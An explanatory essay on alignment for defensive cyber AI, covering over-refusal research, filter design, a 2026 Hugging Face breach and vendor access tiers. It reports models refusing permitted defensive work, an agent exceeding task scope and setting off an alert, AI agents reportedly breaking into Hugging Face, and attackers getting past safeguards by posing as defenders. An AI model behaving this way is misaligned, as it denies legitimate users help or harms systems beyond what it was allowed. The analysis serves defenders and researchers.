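# Whether AI for cyber defence needs different alignment from general assistants

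## Why attackers and defenders ask for the same things

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against people who try to break into them, steal from them or disable them. Much of the work is reading source code, activity logs, suspicious files and notices of newly found flaws. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this kind of reading fast. Once a developer connects one to tools, it can also run commands and test systems by itself, and is then called an agent. Security teams want this help, but so do criminals and hostile states, so the companies that make the models train and filter them to refuse much of what an attacker might ask, including many requests that defenders also make.

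A *general assistant* is a model that a company offers to the public with its standard safeguards on. *Defensive cyber AI* is a model or agent for people who protect systems, with settings or training meant for that work. Whether defensive cyber AI needs different alignment from a general assistant depends first on how much the defender's work overlaps with the attacker's, which varies by task.

### The work of defence

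Defenders and attackers both search for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let someone do what the owner never meant to allow. Defenders want to repair them and attackers want to use them, but the search is the same. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, give the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common web vulnerabilities, which may be a routine test or the start of a breach. They then extend the request. If the user also wants an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, for whatever the scan finds, the model does the main technical work of an attack. If the user also wants it to find exposed targets on the internet and run the exploit against them, the attacker has little left to do. Many defenders need the exploit, but hardly any need that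 last step. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, points out that even repair can help attackers, who can sometimes build an exploit from a published vulnerability report or from the patch that fixes the flaw.

Malware analysis is closer to prohibited use. Malware is software written to do harm, and an analyst takes a captured sample apart to learn what it does, how it hides and whom it contacts. Anthropic's notes on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, list reverse-engineering malware as a benign use and debugging or modifying malware as a prohibited one. An analyst who has to get a broken sample running to observe it is doing some of both. In October 2026, Anthropic still warned on the help page for its *Cyber Verification Program*, which grants vetted professionals wider use, that filters might interrupt malware analysis by everyone else.

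Incident response is what a team does once someone has broken in. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's guidance, says that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and teams usually recovered within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. Responders have to establish the sequence of events and the root cause. They also have to look for persistence, meaning whatever the intruder left behind to get back in, including on machines that nobody yet suspects. To get a model's help with this, a responder will paste in the intruder's own commands and files and ask what they do and where else they would work. Defensive work "often looks exactly like offense", according to Scale Labs, a research group at the company Scale AI that has measured how often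 models refuse such requests.

The overlap is complete in penetration testing, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre defines in *CHECK penetration testing* as trying to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The people who carry out such an authorised attack are the red team, and those who defend against it are the blue team. Testers have to exploit a vulnerability to confirm that it exists, because a scanner can show only that it may exist, according to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 manual from the US standards agency. NIST divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In the planning phase, nobody touches a system. The parties set rules and goals, and management documents its approval. That approval sets the *authorised scope*, the systems and actions that the owner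 has approved for the task, and without it the later phases would be a break-in.

A *dual-use request* is one whose answer would help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic sorts security requests for Fable 5 into four categories. Ransomware and sabotage of physical machinery are prohibited. Exploit development and penetration testing are high-risk dual use, finding flaws that other tools already find is low-risk dual use, and patching and log analysis are benign. The boundaries are imprecise, and Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of the things on the prohibited list. It says that legitimate high-risk requests differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

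Neither fact is in the technical content of the request. The user can state them, but so can a liar. Linder and colleagues showed that models handle such statements badly. They gave three leading models two requests for identical actions, involving stored credentials and the deletion of logs, with different opening words. All three models refused one version and carried out the other. Linder and colleagues propose disregarding stated purpose and rating the content of a request on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

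Rating requests this way would make refusals more consistent and harder to argue away. It cannot tell an authorised tester from an intruder who sends the same words, because it is designed to give both the same rating. If a system needs to tell them apart, it has to use information from outside the request. Linder and colleagues accept that rating requests one at a time also fails to catch an attacker who splits a job into pieces that each look harmless.

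### Where a refusal comes from

People use "alignment" for almost anything that makes an AI system act as its makers intend. Here it means only the behaviour trained into a model, not the filters, permissions and monitoring that people place around it. Anthropic makes much the same distinction when it lists safety training separately from classifiers (small models that sort text into permitted and forbidden), access controls and monitoring after the fact.

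A refusal can be a *model-level refusal*, which the model learned to make in training, or it can come from a *system-level safeguard*, a separate filter that screens requests or answers and can block them whatever the model would say. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with a family of models in July, distinguishes between the two. OpenAI trained the models to refuse certain requests, and it tests those refusals with the filters off so that the result reflects the model alone.

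The filters are turned back on when the models are in service. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns a sensitive subject. If it does, a slower model compares the content with a ranked list of threats and blocks anything that ranks too high. In the two larger models of the family, additional classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes an answer. If they detect a warning sign, the output pauses and a separate check determines whether it resumes.

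A model-level refusal usually arrives as an ordinary reply, which the user can dispute. A system-level block can instead appear as an error message. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, describes being blocked in Anthropic's programming tool and reproduces the error message, which included a link to a form for requesting an adjustment.

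A vendor can loosen a filter for one customer without retraining the model. A trained refusal stays with the model wherever it is deployed, so the model may still refuse requests from defenders who are exempt from the filter. Training the model to be more helpful doesn't help users whose requests the filter blocks first.

*Over-refusal*, refusing a legitimate and allowed request, can happen in both places, and sometimes the vendor chooses it. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its Fable 5 classifiers, made up of requests it would prefer to allow but blocks so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

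### What the model helps with, what its tools may do, and who watches

The question of whether defenders need different alignment covers what the model will help with, what its tools may do, and who monitors it, so refusals are only part of the matter. An arrangement can get one of these right and another badly wrong.

An agent that agrees to help can still do the wrong thing with its tools. *Scope adherence* is how reliably an agent stays within its authorised scope without having to be stopped. Human testers can also stray out of scope, and NIST's manual cautions them against accidentally scanning neighbours' wireless devices. Agents also tend to press on with a task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 rarely went beyond what the user had asked for, but did so more often than its predecessor. In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates models, GPT-5.6 was given an impossible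 task. It ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. A refusal policy would not have helped, because the agent was right to accept the task but went wrong in how it pursued it. The older remedy is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires.

Monitoring gives a vendor options besides simply allowing or refusing a request. *Navigating Dual-Use*, an essay by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive skill, lists three: allow the request and monitor, allow it after checking the user's identity, or refuse and keep monitoring. OpenAI reviews accounts whose activity crosses a risk threshold, automatically and sometimes by hand, and may restrict or ban them. This catches patterns that no single request reveals. It also has a drawback for honest users. Nelson and colleagues warn that incident records can include details of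 exploited vulnerabilities and recent breaches, and that only authorised staff should see them. A vendor that keeps conversations to look for misuse ends up holding some of those details.

There are, broadly, three ways to supply a model to defenders:

- **The same model with different filters.** The vendor checks who the user is and relaxes the system-level safeguards. It can reverse the decision and goes on watching, but whatever refusals it trained into the model remain.
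- **A separately trained model.** The vendor trains a *cyber-permissive model*, a variant that refuses fewer security requests. This reaches the trained refusals. It also creates a second model whose other behaviour somebody has to test, and which would be worth stealing.
- **A model the defender runs alone.** The team downloads an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can run on their own machines. No vendor can block the work or read the evidence. Nor will a vendor notice misuse, and an attacker can download the same file.

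These can be combined, and all of them leave the permissions of the agent's tools to be settled separately.

### What an identity check changes

The first two arrangements usually depend on knowing who is asking. Without that knowledge, a filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose users send a model 100,000 security requests, of which 1% are malicious, and the filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 10% of the rest. It stops 900 of the 1,000 malicious requests and 9,900 of the 99,000 legitimate ones, so eleven of every twelve blocked requests are legitimate.

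Now suppose the vendor keeps the same filter but checks identities and admits a group in which only 1 request in 10,000 is malicious.

| Out of 100,000 requests (invented figures) | Open to everyone | Vetted group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 1,000 | 10 |
| Malicious requests stopped | 900 | 9 |
| Malicious requests let through | 100 | 1 |
| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | 9,900 | 9,999 |
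| Wrong blocks for each malicious request stopped | 11 | 1,111 |

Axelsson described this effect in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which showed that the false-alarm rate limits the performance of intrusion detection systems. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on innocent activity produces far more false alarms than true ones. In the vetted group, the identity check has already removed nearly all the malicious requests, but the filter still blocks legitimate ones at the same rate to catch the few that remain. Switching it off for this group would let through nine more malicious requests and 9,999 more legitimate ones, which is a strong argument for giving vetted defenders a looser filter.

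The invented rates are plausible, since OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a test set built to be difficult. But rates for single requests understate the burden on agents, which work through long chains of requests. If each request had an independent 10% chance of being wrongly blocked, a responder's agent would get through twenty in a row without interruption only about 12% of the time. OpenAI relies on long chains hindering attackers too, because serious offensive help takes dozens to hundreds of turns. Getting round the safeguards again at every turn would soon take an attacker a lot of effort.

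The example counts every malicious request and every wrong block equally, however much harm each does. If a wrong block does one unit of harm, a filter applied to all users is worthwhile when the average malicious request it stops would have done more than 11 units. For the vetted group, the threshold is 1,111 units. Answering a question about a suspicious log entry will do far less damage than that, but providing a working exploit against a hospital network could do far more. Linder and colleagues stress that a small fraction of attacks does a disproportionate share of the damage, and that the risk is concentrated in a few highly capable actors.

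Those people are also the most likely to pass an identity check, because faking a credible employer or taking over a real defender's account takes skill and patience. OpenAI requires individual members of its vetted programme to turn on stronger account protection to keep access to its most capable security models. Anyone who gets in gains more *offensive uplift* (the extra ability to attack that a model gives a person) than they would from the public version. Ten malicious requests from such a person could do more damage than the thousand from the public.

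## How often models refused students defending live networks

To measure over-refusal, researchers need requests they know are legitimate. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), all at Scale AI, used requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC), a US contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional red teams. They analysed 2,390 conversations, each with one prompt and one answer from one of three 2024 models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B.

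The models refused 291 of the prompts, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues count every prompt as legitimate defensive work because of where it came from, which is mostly fair. But in the one refused prompt they print in full, a student asks for a tool that tries default passwords across a network, to train competitors. That may well be authorised, but it is closer to attack than defence.

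Campbell and colleagues counted refusals using software that searched each answer for phrases such as "I'm unable to" or "could be used for". Any match counted as a refusal, even though one of the phrases, "potentially malicious", might appear in a good answer about malware. To check the software, three of the researchers read 200 answers. The software agreed with their majority verdict on 80% of the answers, but it classified 50% as refusals, compared with the readers' 35%. The researchers infer that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

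The overall refusal rate may well be right, even though about a third of the answers counted towards it were wrongly flagged. The reported figures fit only one breakdown, in which readers confirmed 65 of the 100 answers that the software had flagged as refusals and found 5 refusals among the 100 it had passed. In the full data, the software passed far more answers than it flagged, so even a low miss rate leaves many refusals uncounted. If the same error rates held throughout, about 189 of the 291 flagged answers were real refusals, and the software missed about 105 others. That makes 294 refusals, almost exactly the published 291. Comparisons between small groups of prompts are less reliable.

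It is also unclear how much the refusals harmed the students' performance. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but their paper gives no result.

### Attack words and closeness in meaning

Campbell and colleagues list eleven words as attack vocabulary, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing at least one of these words and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. The researchers call the second group "semantically equivalent", but they didn't match the prompts in pairs. Students who write "payload" are probably asking for different things from students who don't, and some of those things will be riskier. In an appendix, the researchers propose testing the effect of the words themselves by rewriting refused prompts without them, but they report a result only for a different rewrite, which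 removed claims of authorisation.

The listed words were also rare. The published percentages imply that about 118 prompts contained one, and that these prompts account for about 36 of the 291 refusals. About seven-eighths of the refusals were therefore responses to prompts with none of the listed words.

The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, which means tightening a machine's settings so that an intruder has less to exploit. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response, but none for log analysis. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse defenders most often on the tasks where help is most important.

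Keywords decided these labels too, and each prompt went into the first category it matched in a fixed order. Log analysis came last, so a question about logs that mentioned a breach or a password went into another category, and the zero for log analysis is partly due to this sorting. The text gives no counts by task, so 43.8% could mean 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160. It is also odd that hardening was refused most often, since it resembles attack less than the other three tasks do. The list of refusal phrases may explain this, because good advice on hardening often warns that a setting is "potentially dangerous", and that phrase counted as a refusal.

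Campbell and colleagues also tested which features of a prompt predict a refusal. They trained classifiers on different kinds of information about the prompts and scored each one by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen refused prompt as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only whether a prompt contained attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, scored 0.827.

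The listed words do not explain the refusals. Knowing which prompts contained them predicted refusals little better than guessing, while the overall meaning of the prompt predicted them well. Refused prompts also tended to be similar in meaning. Among the ten prompts nearest in meaning to a refused one, the models had refused 32.7% on average, against 12.3% for the neighbours of an answered one. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to avoid requests close in meaning to harmful ones, and that these include much defensive work. For example, a defender who asks how an intruder's foothold survives a restart is asking nearly the same thing as someone who wants to build one.

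The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison understates the effect of attack words, because a feature that occurs in 5% of prompts can't help to rank the other 95%, however strongly the models react to it. On the counts above, attack words alone would score only about 0.54, even though refusals are nearly three times as common in prompts that contain them. Embeddings also carry information about individual words, including those not on the list. So the test makes it unlikely that the eleven listed words caused most of the refusals, but other words might have. Either way, avoiding the listed words would not have prevented many of the refusals.

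### What newer models refuse

These rates are out of date because developers have since replaced the models several times. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of security tests from Meta, had already introduced the false refusal rate, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that a model refuses. Several models refused less than 15% of these prompts, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. The test reported these rates alongside how often each model complied with requests to help with attacks, because a model that refuses nothing has a perfect false refusal rate of 0%.

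*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the fullest recent measurement. The researchers made three requests about each of 430 pieces of vulnerable software: to find and explain a flaw, to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to write a working exploit. Security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how far it would take someone towards an attack. The ratings seem meaningful, because one model built 26 of 27 exploits when given the proofs of concept rated 4, up from 15 without them. Requests for explanations, and for proofs of concept rated 1 or 2, counted as safe, which made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

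Five of the seven closed models (models that only their makers can run) blocked every risky request, but they also blocked between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. All five refused every proof of concept, however harmless, which accounts for 27 percentage points of each model's figure. GPT-6 Astra refused almost no other safe requests. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest figure, which implies that it also refused about half of the requests only to find and explain a flaw. Anthropic says that its filters for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 allow vulnerability discovery in source code at every access level. If Opus 5.5 follows the same rule, its filters blocked a good deal of work they were meant to allow, although some of the blocks may have come when the model began probing a running program to confirm what it had found.

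The other two closed models were more permissive, but no better at telling the cases apart. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the less dangerous proofs of concept and 75.8% of the more dangerous ones. This suggests that refusals depend on something other than risk, and it is better evidence than the NCCDC data because here experts had rated the risk of each request separately.

These figures don't show that over-refusal has grown since 2024, because the students asked about many topics, including firewalls and passwords, while every request in CyberDualEval concerned a vulnerability. But the source of the refusals does seem to have changed. Campbell and colleagues looked for refusals in the wording of the models' replies. In CyberDualEval, system-level safeguards produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, either by stopping the answer or by passing the request to another model. The models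 would probably refuse more by themselves than this figure suggests, since they can't refuse a request that a filter has already intercepted.

In October, Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that, in tests without those filters, Claude Haiku 5.5 assisted with 98.9% of sensitive but permitted security requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. It also refused 84.3% of prohibited requests, up from 66.6%. So a developer can reduce both kinds of error at once, and by this measure at least one current model now rarely refuses legitimate work because of its training. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, reports that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

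*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security testing in two or three of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, and the researchers were also arguing for their own security models.

Campbell and colleagues argue that these refusals hinder only defenders, because attackers can use models without safeguards. CyberDualEval supports their claim that such models are available. The three open-weight models it tested refused at most ten of 1,290 requests, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. Defenders can download the same models, as responders at Hugging Face did when general assistants refused to help them during a breach in July 2026. But staff whose company allows only a vendor's hosted models don't have that option.

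### Claims of authorisation

Students sometimes told the models that they were allowed to do what they were asking about, and this seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts containing a phrase such as "blue team", "authorized" or "our network", and 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues had the prompts rewritten without these claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The highest rate in the study, 50.0%, was for prompts with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, compared with 28.7% for those with an attack word alone.

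The 50.0% refusal rate is very uncertain. The published percentages imply that only about ten prompts had both features and that the models refused about five of them. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

The rewriting test is better evidence, because it compares requests with altered versions of themselves. But in the example the paper prints, the rewrite did not simply remove a claim of authorisation. It also changed the student's stated purpose, and it kept a mention of a cybersecurity contest, which could itself suggest authorisation. The whole fall amounts to about ten answers, and some of it could be chance, because models choose their words partly at random and an unchanged prompt that fails once may succeed on a second try. Campbell and colleagues report no second try with the original wording.

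*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, a study of legal work from October, offers a cleaner comparison. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and crime, both alone and after an opening line in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or counsel to a supreme court. They ran the models on their own machine, so no vendor's filter could interfere, and turned off random variation in the answers. Refusals rose significantly in three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen 3, rarely refused in either case. On paragraphs from real Swiss judgments, the claim to work for a supreme court raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate in English from 18.8% to 69.0%. The study did not test a neutral opening line, so the mention of a court may have caused some of the increase, regardless of the authority the user claimed.

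The results are less consistent in security. Saebo and colleagues repeated 50 of their tasks with four opening statements, in which the user claimed to be a student with a lab assignment, a member of the product's security team, a penetration tester with written authorisation, or a researcher running a benchmark. Three of the five models they tested barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5 became less helpful, agreeing to 39 of the 73 safe requests without a statement and between 27 and 37 with one. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, refusing 42 of the 77 risky requests without a statement and between 16 and 39 with one. The student statement had the largest effect on both models. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smallest of these changes could be chance.

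The finding that claims of authorisation raise refusals therefore holds for some models, while in others such claims lower them. Linder and colleagues similarly found that an opening sentence could turn a refusal into compliance. Opus 5.5's reaction probably comes from the filter, which made nearly all of that model's refusals in the main test. A defender can't know in advance whether a truthful claim of authorisation will make a refusal more or less likely.

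Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise. A justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that people trying to trick it often say they are authorised. They regard both as failures, but the second looks more like sound reasoning, since an attacker can easily type the same claim. The claim's value as evidence depends on whether attackers or defenders make it more often. About one in twenty prompts in the NCCDC data contained such a claim. If attackers included one in half of their requests, its presence would multiply the odds that the sender is an attacker by about ten, and greater suspicion would be justified.

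Refusing could still be wrong. If attackers sent 1 in 100 of all requests, they would send about 9 in 100 of those that include a claim, and the other 91 would be honest. The NCCDC data can't show how often attackers make such claims, because it contains no attackers.

Campbell and colleagues want models to weigh intent and authorisation instead of resemblance to harmful text. They suggest training models to learn from past over-refusals and consider more of the conversation. A long record of someone cleaning up after a break-in is harder to fake than one sentence claiming authorisation, but the user still supplies both. CyberDualEval's scoring disregards users' claims of authorisation, as Linder and colleagues recommend, and counts refusing to provide an exploit as correct even when the user says the client has given written permission.

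The alternative is to establish authorisation through something the user can't type. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) takes a step towards this by asking for authorisation to be a system signal, "not just text in a prompt". For example, a vendor could attach the signal to an account after checking the holder's employer. To prevent trained refusals as well, training would have to teach the model to rely on the signal but not on the same words from a user.

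This matters most for agents. A security agent's standing instructions will normally say that it is authorised to investigate threats, and Campbell and colleagues warn that this statement may itself provoke refusals. A student can reword a refused question, but an agent may stop halfway and leave the machine exposed. In CyberDualEval, Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (word fragments) before a filter stopped it. A signal that the model trusts can show that someone works in security, but not that the owner of a particular server has agreed to a particular test. A human tester has to show both, and the owner's agreement changes with every contract.

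## Hugging Face's investigators blocked during a breach

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in on the company's own systems. They had full authority to do this work, but the hosted models they tried first blocked it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to AI agents acting on their own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported that the agents were OpenAI models that OpenAI was testing internally with their refusals reduced.

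### Reading 17,000 events

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a language model it already used to sort its monitoring alerts. The responders then had to put more than 17,000 logged events in order, find out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and tell real damage from decoys. They also wanted indicators of compromise, the traces a team can use to recognise the same intruder on other machines. Reading the log by hand was impractical because most of the intruder's actions had failed and the ones that mattered were scattered among them.

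The responders gave the log to AI agents, which first used leading models from commercial providers. The agents' requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, as Hugging Face put it, the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face said the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

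EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's team used GLM-5.2 for the forensic review, after containing the intrusion. The headline of AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) therefore overstates what the model did. On EconoTimes' account, the blocked requests did not prolong the intrusion, but they threatened to delay finding out what the intruder had done. On 16 July, Hugging Face still could not say whether the intruder had reached any customer data. Its later reconstruction found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was in five datasets.

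Hugging Face published that reconstruction on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The report also named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The first disclosure had mentioned "providers" in the plural, so another company's models may also have blocked some of the work.

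Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly about the refusals. According to AsiaOne, the company did not immediately respond when asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, a few days before Hugging Face named Anthropic's models. Anthropic did respond to the breach itself by reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations.

The account of the refusals comes only from Hugging Face, whose disclosure includes no count or example of the blocked requests. The company also has a commercial interest in open models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) points out that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already opposed restrictions on them. Still, the central claim is easy to believe because the closed models blocked many safe requests in CyberDualEval.

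### The company's conclusions, and other people's

Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. The aim was to avoid being locked out and to keep the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside their own company. Hugging Face added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its experience on to the providers.

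Delangue wrote on X that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions". He told Forlini that a team responding to an incident can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious files or its account flagged. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former lead adviser on AI, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble.

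Sacks's conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The investigators used GLM-5.2 to read the record of an attack that had already happened, and a vendor could allow that without letting everyone ask for new exploits. The case also doesn't show how much safeguards hinder ordinary attackers, because outsiders could not have obtained the models that broke in. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, made a narrower argument to AsiaOne, that safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. Campbell and colleagues make a similar argument.

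GLM-5.2 is one of those models. Three weeks before the disclosure, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were worried the model was making advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible. It cost roughly half as much to run as the American models it rivalled. The lack of controls that worried the researchers also helped the responders. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, wanted American companies to keep their safeguards but offer controlled access instead of refusing all users alike.

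### Whether training, filters or earlier access would have helped

Training the models differently would probably have helped little, because most of the blocking seems to have come from filters, as it did in CyberDualEval. On 30 June, nine days before the attack began, Anthropic said that a request had to "look very clearly safe" to avoid triggering Fable's filters, according to the technology news site The Stack. A log full of attack commands can't meet that standard, even if the model behind the filter has been trained to analyse such logs. "Refused" could also mean that the models themselves turned down some requests, and training would matter for those.

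GLM-5.2 analysed the log, although it is a general model for reasoning and coding and wasn't sold as a security product. For this task, the responders needed a competent model that would read the evidence, but it didn't need special defensive training. The case can't show whether Opus or Fable would have analysed the log better if allowed to, since neither completed the analysis.

A different filter looks more promising. Anthropic classes log analysis and reverse-engineering malware as benign for Fable 5, so the filter was probably blocking work that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. One remedy would be to judge a request by what the answer would let someone do, as Linder and colleagues propose, and to give less weight to how alarming the pasted material looks. For example, the filter could allow a request for a timeline of a finished attack, since writing one does not carry out any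 part of a new attack.

Some of the responders' other questions are harder to distinguish from an attacker's. An intruder could pose as the victim, paste in a record of failed attempts and ask why the attempts failed. A list of exposed credentials, with what each one gives access to, is as useful to an attacker as to the owner. Attackers in recent breaches have already got help from models by presenting their work as defensive, according to AsiaOne. A filter could plausibly allow timelines, indicators of compromise and explanations of what a command did, while blocking new or repaired attack code. Those allowances would have covered most of what Hugging Face needed.

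Blocking even a small part of such a log can spoil the analysis. Hugging Face sorted the recovered actions into about 6,280 groups, so a filter that blocked only 5% of them would have removed about 314. A filter is most likely to block the entries that look most like an attack, which are the ones an investigator most needs to understand.

The third possibility is vetted access arranged beforehand. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had been available since Claude Opus 4.7 launched in April, as Helton noted. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention applying to it. The company wrote that it had not anticipated the constraint on its choice of models, which suggests that it had not arranged access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its equivalent programme only after the breach.

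Approval would have solved only part of the problem. In July, the programme covered Opus and Sonnet models, so it would not have loosened the filters on Fable. Anthropic says the programme also left some blocks in place for everyone, including those on ransomware code and mass data theft. Records of a real intrusion may well contain such material. Even now, Anthropic warns approved users that they may meet refusals and blocks on permitted work.

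Nor would approval have kept the evidence in-house, because the programme normally requires Anthropic to retain customers' data.

### Two days of review against hours of analysis

The agents' recorded actions ran for about four and a half days, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the extracts in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Anthropic now aims to answer applications for the tier that covers incident response within two days, which is nearly as long as the agents were inside.

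The time responders had after discovering the intrusion matters more than how long it lasted. Hugging Face said in its Thursday disclosure that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If it had applied for access on Monday 13 July under today's target, it could have expected an answer on Wednesday, the day before the disclosure. Under the seven business days that Anthropic was still quoting in October, the answer would have been due on 22 July, whereas GLM-5.2 needed only hours.

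The two-day target is also only for a first response, which may be a request for more information. On some plans, an administrator must then turn on access for the right people. Late approval would still have been of some use, because Hugging Face did not publish its full reconstruction until 27 July. But it would have come too late for the most urgent questions, such as which credentials to revoke.

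A vendor that receives an urgent application from a breached company also has to consider that the intruder may have sent it. The intruder had taken several of Hugging Face's credentials, and the company could not yet be sure which of its accounts were safe. A faster review would make the vendor more likely to approve an intruder's request. But a two-day wait, though reasonable for a team that applies when it has no breach to deal with, is much too long for one that first learns of the programme from an error message during a breach.

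### What a model in-house costs a smaller organisation

Hugging Face's business involves running large models, so it had the hardware and staff to switch models during an investigation, which most companies lack. In a comment on the disclosure, one reader asked whether firms without a large server were "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of NVIDIA's small Spark computers, which "does not cost a fortune", but gave no figures for how fast it would process a log of this size.

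NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4* (2026) is a compressed version of GLM-5.2 whose licence allows commercial use. Hugging Face's catalogue entry, *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*, offers this version on eight rented graphics processors for $22 an hour.

| Use of the rented machine at $22 an hour | Cost |
|---|---|
| One day | $528 |
| Four and a half days, the length of the July attack | $2,376 |
| A full year without a break | $192,720 |

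A small company would not need to pay for the full year, because the service can shut the machine down when nobody is using it. The company could rent one for a few hours every quarter to practise, and otherwise run it only during an incident. These prices are for a single machine, and a company that wanted to work through a log faster would need more.

Renting gives up some of the privacy that Hugging Face valued, because the evidence goes to another company's machines, even though only the customer can use the rented model. That company may be dealing with a breach of its own, as Hugging Face was in July, so a careful plan would include a second supplier.

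The larger cost is probably staff time. Somebody has to choose the model, connect it to the company's logs and test it on a past incident whose outcome is known. The test matters because a model that never refuses can still misread a command or miss a stolen key, and a team has little time to check its work during a breach.

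## OpenAI's access tiers and cyber-permissive models

A defender who can't run a capable model in-house needs a vendor that will relax its safeguards. OpenAI began doing this in February 2026 by loosening its filters for people whose identity it had checked, and in April it also began supplying cyber-permissive models. By August it offered both as *access tiers*, which are levels of permitted use that a vendor grants after checking who the user is and what work they do. It also measured how often the models in each tier refuse the riskiest requests, which provides some figures on what a looser filter achieves without retraining.

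### From February to August 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, together with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and added classifiers to look for suspicious activity. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI conceded that these measures could hinder honest security work. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would run into the safeguards less often, while teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only scheme. The rules still prohibited everyone from stealing data, making or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission.

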